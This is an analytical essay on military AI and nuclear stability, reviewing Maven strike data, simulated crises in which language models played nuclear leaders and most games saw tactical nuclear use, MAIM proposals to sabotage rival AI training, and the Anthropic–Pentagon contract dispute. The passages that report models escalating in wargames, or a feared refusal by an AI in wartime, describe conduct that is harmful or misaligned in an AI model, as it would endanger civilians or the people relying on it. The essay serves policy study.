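More accurate image recognition might not have prevented the strike, because the main fault seems to have been an old record that nobody corrected. This fits Davis's worry about a crowded loop, in which each person can assume that someone else, or the software, has already checked. But an AI system that compared the target list with recent satellite images, or with the analysts' note from 2019, might have stopped the attack. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

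### Early Maven in Somalia

Minab is a single case. In November 2026, Airwars published a study of American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
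| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. A tool designed to find targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes, but policy changes could explain the whole increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules protecting civilians and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes.

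The study cannot separate these causes because the Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used Maven. A better test would compare Somalia with a similar war where the rules changed in the same way but Maven was not used. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to people who claim it did, but a real improvement could have gone unseen because of the same gaps in the data.

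Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which a correct detection may have contributed to a mistake. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his account. Whoever was right, the software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection gave the commander no information about who was inside.

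### What leaders believe

Governments have so far concentrated on making sure that humans make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control any such decision. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in a 2022 United Nations paper that did not mention AI, but Russia joined neither statement.

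The agreement between Biden and Xi is not binding and has no means of verification. Shanahan (September 2026) still called it a "starting point" in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*. He hoped that a planned meeting between President Trump and Xi would begin to turn it into practical measures.

Shanahan thinks the larger danger is AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true". A president could keep full control of the launch order and still give it because of a false picture of events. In 2025 Shanahan had seen no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought it was all but certain to be used in nearby systems, such as conventional intelligence and planning software. Information from those systems reaches nuclear commanders, who may not know that AI helped produce it. Shanahan therefore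 wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, such as language models, in assessments that support nuclear options.

Leaders acted on false beliefs long before AI, and there is no public case of AI misleading a nuclear commander. But Minab suggests how it could happen. An old error stayed in a database, and some of the people using that information expected software to warn them. If a similar error led to an attack on a rival's nuclear base, the rival's leaders would have to guess whether it was a mistake, perhaps within minutes. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would not prevent this. Under Shanahan's proposal, leaders would at least know which claims to question, though they might not have time to do so in a launch-on-warning crisis.

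### Language models in simulated crises

Davis expected AI-assisted wargames to do little harm to stability, but he was thinking of software that adds new conditions to a game or analyses its results. Language models can now play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

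In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever gave in, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

The effect of deadlines only weakly supports Davis's worry about speed. A deadline in the game limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think. A player who knows that the game is about to end may escalate because the opponent will have little chance to respond. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy did not know how long he had.

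The 21 simulated crises also don't show how a government would act with such a model as an adviser. The models faced no real destruction, and newer ones have since replaced all three. The more immediate risk is that officials will use games like these to predict a rival's behaviour and expect nuclear use where human leaders would hold back. Payne considers such simulations useful for studying strategy, but only if researchers calibrate them against how people reason.

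## Can competition in military AI be stabilising?

Davis believes an AI arms race has already begun but could make war between nuclear powers less likely. He expects the United States and its allies to benefit first. AI would help them find the mobile missile batteries that Russian and Chinese anti-access/area-denial (A2/AD) depends on, so American forces could still reach the Baltic states or the South China Sea in a war. Allies would trust American promises more, and Russia and China would have less reason to risk a quick attack. Later, China and Russia would build similar systems, so nobody would keep a decisive lead. In Davis's view, competition that "preserves a balance of power can be stabilizing".

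Davis says competition in military AI can be stabilising "in certain conditions" but never lists them, and the early benefit conflicts with the later one. At first, allies are safer because America is ahead. Once China can find American aircraft carriers as easily as America can find Chinese missile batteries, China's anti-access/area-denial (A2/AD) strategy becomes effective again and the allies lose that reassurance. Davis asks how such capabilities would change Beijing's thinking about the South China Sea, but he doesn't answer.

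A balance is also not enough to prevent a first strike. North and South, in the earlier example, had equal forces and still had a reason to attack first until they hid some of their missiles. If AI made both sides equally good at destroying each other's nuclear forces, a crisis between them would be very dangerous despite the balance. Competition is therefore more likely to help if it produces better decoys and quieter submarines than if it produces better ways to find missiles and submarines.

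### When the losing side has nuclear weapons

Davis raises a strong objection to his own argument. If AI helped the United States win a regional war, Russia or China might "escalate to de-escalate", which means making a limited nuclear or other unconventional attack to shock the enemy into stopping. Better conventional forces might make a war less likely to start but more likely to turn nuclear.

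Suppose the losing side's leaders believe that a limited nuclear strike will either make the enemy back down, without further harm to their own side, or lead to all-out nuclear war. If they consider conventional defeat a tenth as bad as nuclear war, they need to be more than 90 percent sure that the enemy will back down before a strike seems worth the risk. If they consider defeat nine-tenths as bad, perhaps because they expect to be overthrown and killed, anything above 10 percent is enough. The winner's aims therefore matter a great deal. A force that uses AI to destroy command posts deep inside a country will find it hard to persuade that country's leaders that it wants only a limited victory.

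Horowitz is less worried, noting in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. But he also sees a danger that governments will fear losing before they have time to make decisions. They might then adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance permission to fire.

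The war in Ukraine gives some support to the calmer view. Russian forces retreated from most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson in late 2022, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But those defeats did not threaten the Russian government's survival, and Russia was not fighting American troops.

The United States is preparing for limited nuclear use as well. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, cites an August 2026 speech by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief and co-editor of the earlier volume on strategic stability. Colby said Washington would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" that might keep escalation under control. Two opponents cannot both be right if each expects a small nuclear strike to make the other stop.

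### Counting warheads and judging software

A military balance can reassure rivals only if they can see it. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, though some senior American officials still refused to believe it. The defence analyst Iskander Rehman recounts this in an essay for the Modern War Institute, and he expects no such signal when a country first builds AI that surpasses humans. The Chinese company DeepSeek has already surprised American observers with its cheap and capable models. A government that cannot tell whether it has caught up may keep racing when it already has, or overestimate its position and take risks.

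Cold War arms control relied on detailed knowledge of each side's arsenal, and even nuclear weapons are now harder to track. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. According to Perry World House, the two main obstacles to extending it were the war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough given China's nuclear build-up.

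China's growth also makes it harder to say what a balance would be. Suppose three powers have 1,000 warheads each, and each worries that the other two might combine against it with 2,000. If one builds another 1,000 to close the gap, each of the others faces 3,000. The three powers can never all match their combined rivals, but they can all have a second-strike capability. Deterrence theory in its narrow form therefore works better with a third power than Davis's appeal to a balance does.

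AI also differs from nuclear weapons in being a general-purpose technology, which Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, compares to electricity. It can improve intelligence, planning, drones and cyberattacks, each with different effects on deterrence, so there is no single AI balance to measure. Private companies also develop most of it, which could make any agreement between governments less certain. Perry World House thinks people often overstate this obstacle. Companies' testing practices are partly public, so an agreement could refer to these practices more easily than to a secret weapons programme.

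Rehman acknowledges most of these differences but still defends using Cold War theory, provided people apply it with discernment. He argues that no other body of strategic thought deals as thoroughly with mutual vulnerability, escalation and technological disruption. He expects AI to accelerate and distort the existing contest between nuclear powers without ending it. Uncertainty about decoys could even discourage a first strike.

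This is a good defence of the theory's questions, such as whether each side could retaliate and whether either would gain by attacking first. It gives less support for expecting competition to settle into a stable balance. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest that the closest parallel is the beginning of the Cold War. Strategists needed decades to work out a new security order, and the world survived several close calls partly by luck.

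### How long would a lead last?

Davis is confident that leads will be temporary, partly because he sees AI as an enabling tool that improves existing weapons and is available to everyone. He thought general AI was "a long way" off. According to Pruet and colleagues, AI can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts. By late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

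AI systems may still fall short of Davis's standard for general AI. Horowitz also points out that the definition of AI keeps changing, because people tend to stop calling a capability AI once computers have it. But systems do not have to meet any particular definition of general AI to speed up military research, and faster research could change how much a lead is worth.

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing improve ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, while the US Navy was still introducing submarines designed for a much slower contest. A rival one year behind the leader would lack ten years of progress at the old rate. That disadvantage might be temporary, as Davis expects, but still large enough to decide a war. Pimpale's argument about a disarming strike depends on such a gap.

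But armed forces may be too slow to exploit such a lead. Perry World House argues that the speed at which militaries absorb AI matters more for reducing nuclear risk than the speed at which AI improves. One American official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that a commercial model at home could help do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where the AI could not read email or run agents. If that is typical, a country's best laboratory may be far ahead of its rivals while its armed forces are not, and a rival with weaker models could catch up by using them better.

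### Deterring superintelligence

Some strategists would rather prevent a decisive lead than wait for rivals to catch up. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a way to do this that borrows from MAD. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such an AI might let a country find every enemy submarine or build a working missile shield, but it would endanger everyone if the country lost control of it.

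In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to threaten any rival AI project that aims at dominance. A state could secretly corrupt a training run, launch an open cyberattack, or bomb the data centres. They expect this threat to deter every state from trying to get far ahead. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and argue that the leading AI powers are already in it, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that states agree on clear steps of escalation, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities.

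MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late, whereas under MAD a state can wait and still retaliate after an attack. A government that suspects a rival is close to superintelligence therefore has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States then lived with a nuclear-armed China, but a state that expects superintelligence to give its rival complete control might not accept that rival's success.

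Lonergan doubts that states could make the threat clear enough to work. They would have to say which step is forbidden, but nobody knows what a superintelligent military system would look like or which signs would show that a rival was close. The proposal also assumes that there is a definite threshold and that an army could quickly use whatever a laboratory invents. If everyone believes the prize is enormous, threats may not deter anyone. Lonergan accepts that data centres, chips and power supplies give rivals something to threaten, but thinks deterring particular uses of AI in particular crises is more realistic.

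*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on AI projects staying vulnerable, but their owners have good reasons to protect them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if the projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be "dangerously unstable". A dispute over a computer cluster could then start the kind of war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

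### Asia and Europe since 2019

Davis forecast that AI-supported ISR would affect stability in Asia and Europe within five to ten years, that is, between 2024 and 2029. The technology has arrived roughly on time, but its effect on stability is much harder to judge.

In Ukraine, both armies have deployed many decoys that imitate the appearance, radar signature and heat of real weapons, so that the enemy wastes ammunition. Rehman sees this as part of a long contest in which AI will sometimes favour the side searching and sometimes the side hiding. That fits Davis's prediction that new sensors would provoke countermeasures. The war does not show that the United States and its allies could use AI to defeat Russian A2/AD, because they have not fought Russia. The American campaign against Iran showed how much faster Maven can make targeting, but Iran is a far weaker opponent than Russia or China.

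Davis placed China close behind the United States in putting AI into military use. According to Rehman, Chinese analysts have discussed using large shoals of underwater drones to follow American missile submarines through narrow waters. That would be a step towards a counterforce strike, so China could catch up in a way that makes both countries less secure. But these discussions don't show that China has a working system, and its real capability is hard to judge from outside. Lonergan notes that the two governments have also struggled to agree on what human control of an AI-enabled weapon means.

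The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is a hard case for Davis, who expects regional and nuclear deterrence to strengthen each other. Both countries had nuclear weapons, yet India carried out air strikes deep inside Pakistan, and the fighting escalated quickly before ending within days. Deterrence failed to prevent the conflict, though it may have helped to limit it. Strategists call this pattern the stability-instability paradox. If each side is confident that the other will not start a nuclear war, both may feel freer to fight a smaller one. A more secure nuclear balance could therefore make some regional wars more likely.

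It is unclear how much AI-supported ISR affected the fighting, but AI did produce some of the propaganda, including a fake video that spread online in which a Pakistani army spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two jets. Davis had warned that deepfakes could inflame the public or mislead leaders in a crisis. The video may have influenced public opinion, but there is no public evidence that it changed a military decision, and Pakistan's leaders knew how many aircraft they had lost.

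### Dependence on private companies

Davis saw that the US government had "little choice" but to depend heavily on private companies for AI, and he worried that it could lose access to the best people and technology as a result. His example was Google, which he accused of accommodating Chinese censorship while opposing work on Maven. After withdrawing from Maven, Google did not stay out of military work. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, lists it with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies working closely with the American military.

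A more serious dispute involved Anthropic, which signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Maven included workflows built with the company's Claude software. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it made him fear that the software might refuse to work in the next fight. According to Fortune (2026), he warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military was "so dependent on a software provider" and had no alternative.

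Anthropic wanted guarantees that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it refused. On 3 March he declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The United States had gone to war with Iran on 28 February, days before Hegseth's declaration, using targeting software that relied partly on Anthropic.

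The Pentagon replaced Claude fairly quickly. Michael told reporters on 10 September, about a week after the 180 days ran out, that around 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. Maven had moved months earlier. Michael told Vincent that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. He also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT, though he is not a neutral judge.

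Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, still treated the request as undecided on 20 November and thought the court would probably grant it.

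The dispute confirms Davis's warning that a company's policies can affect what the military can use. It also shows that the government can switch suppliers within months when several companies offer similar models. Switching would be much harder if one company were far ahead of the others, or if a dispute broke out during a war. Rehman suggests that Washington could then use emergency laws, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, to compel a company to help. But a rival state could not be sure how quickly that would work, and might see the dispute as a chance to act.
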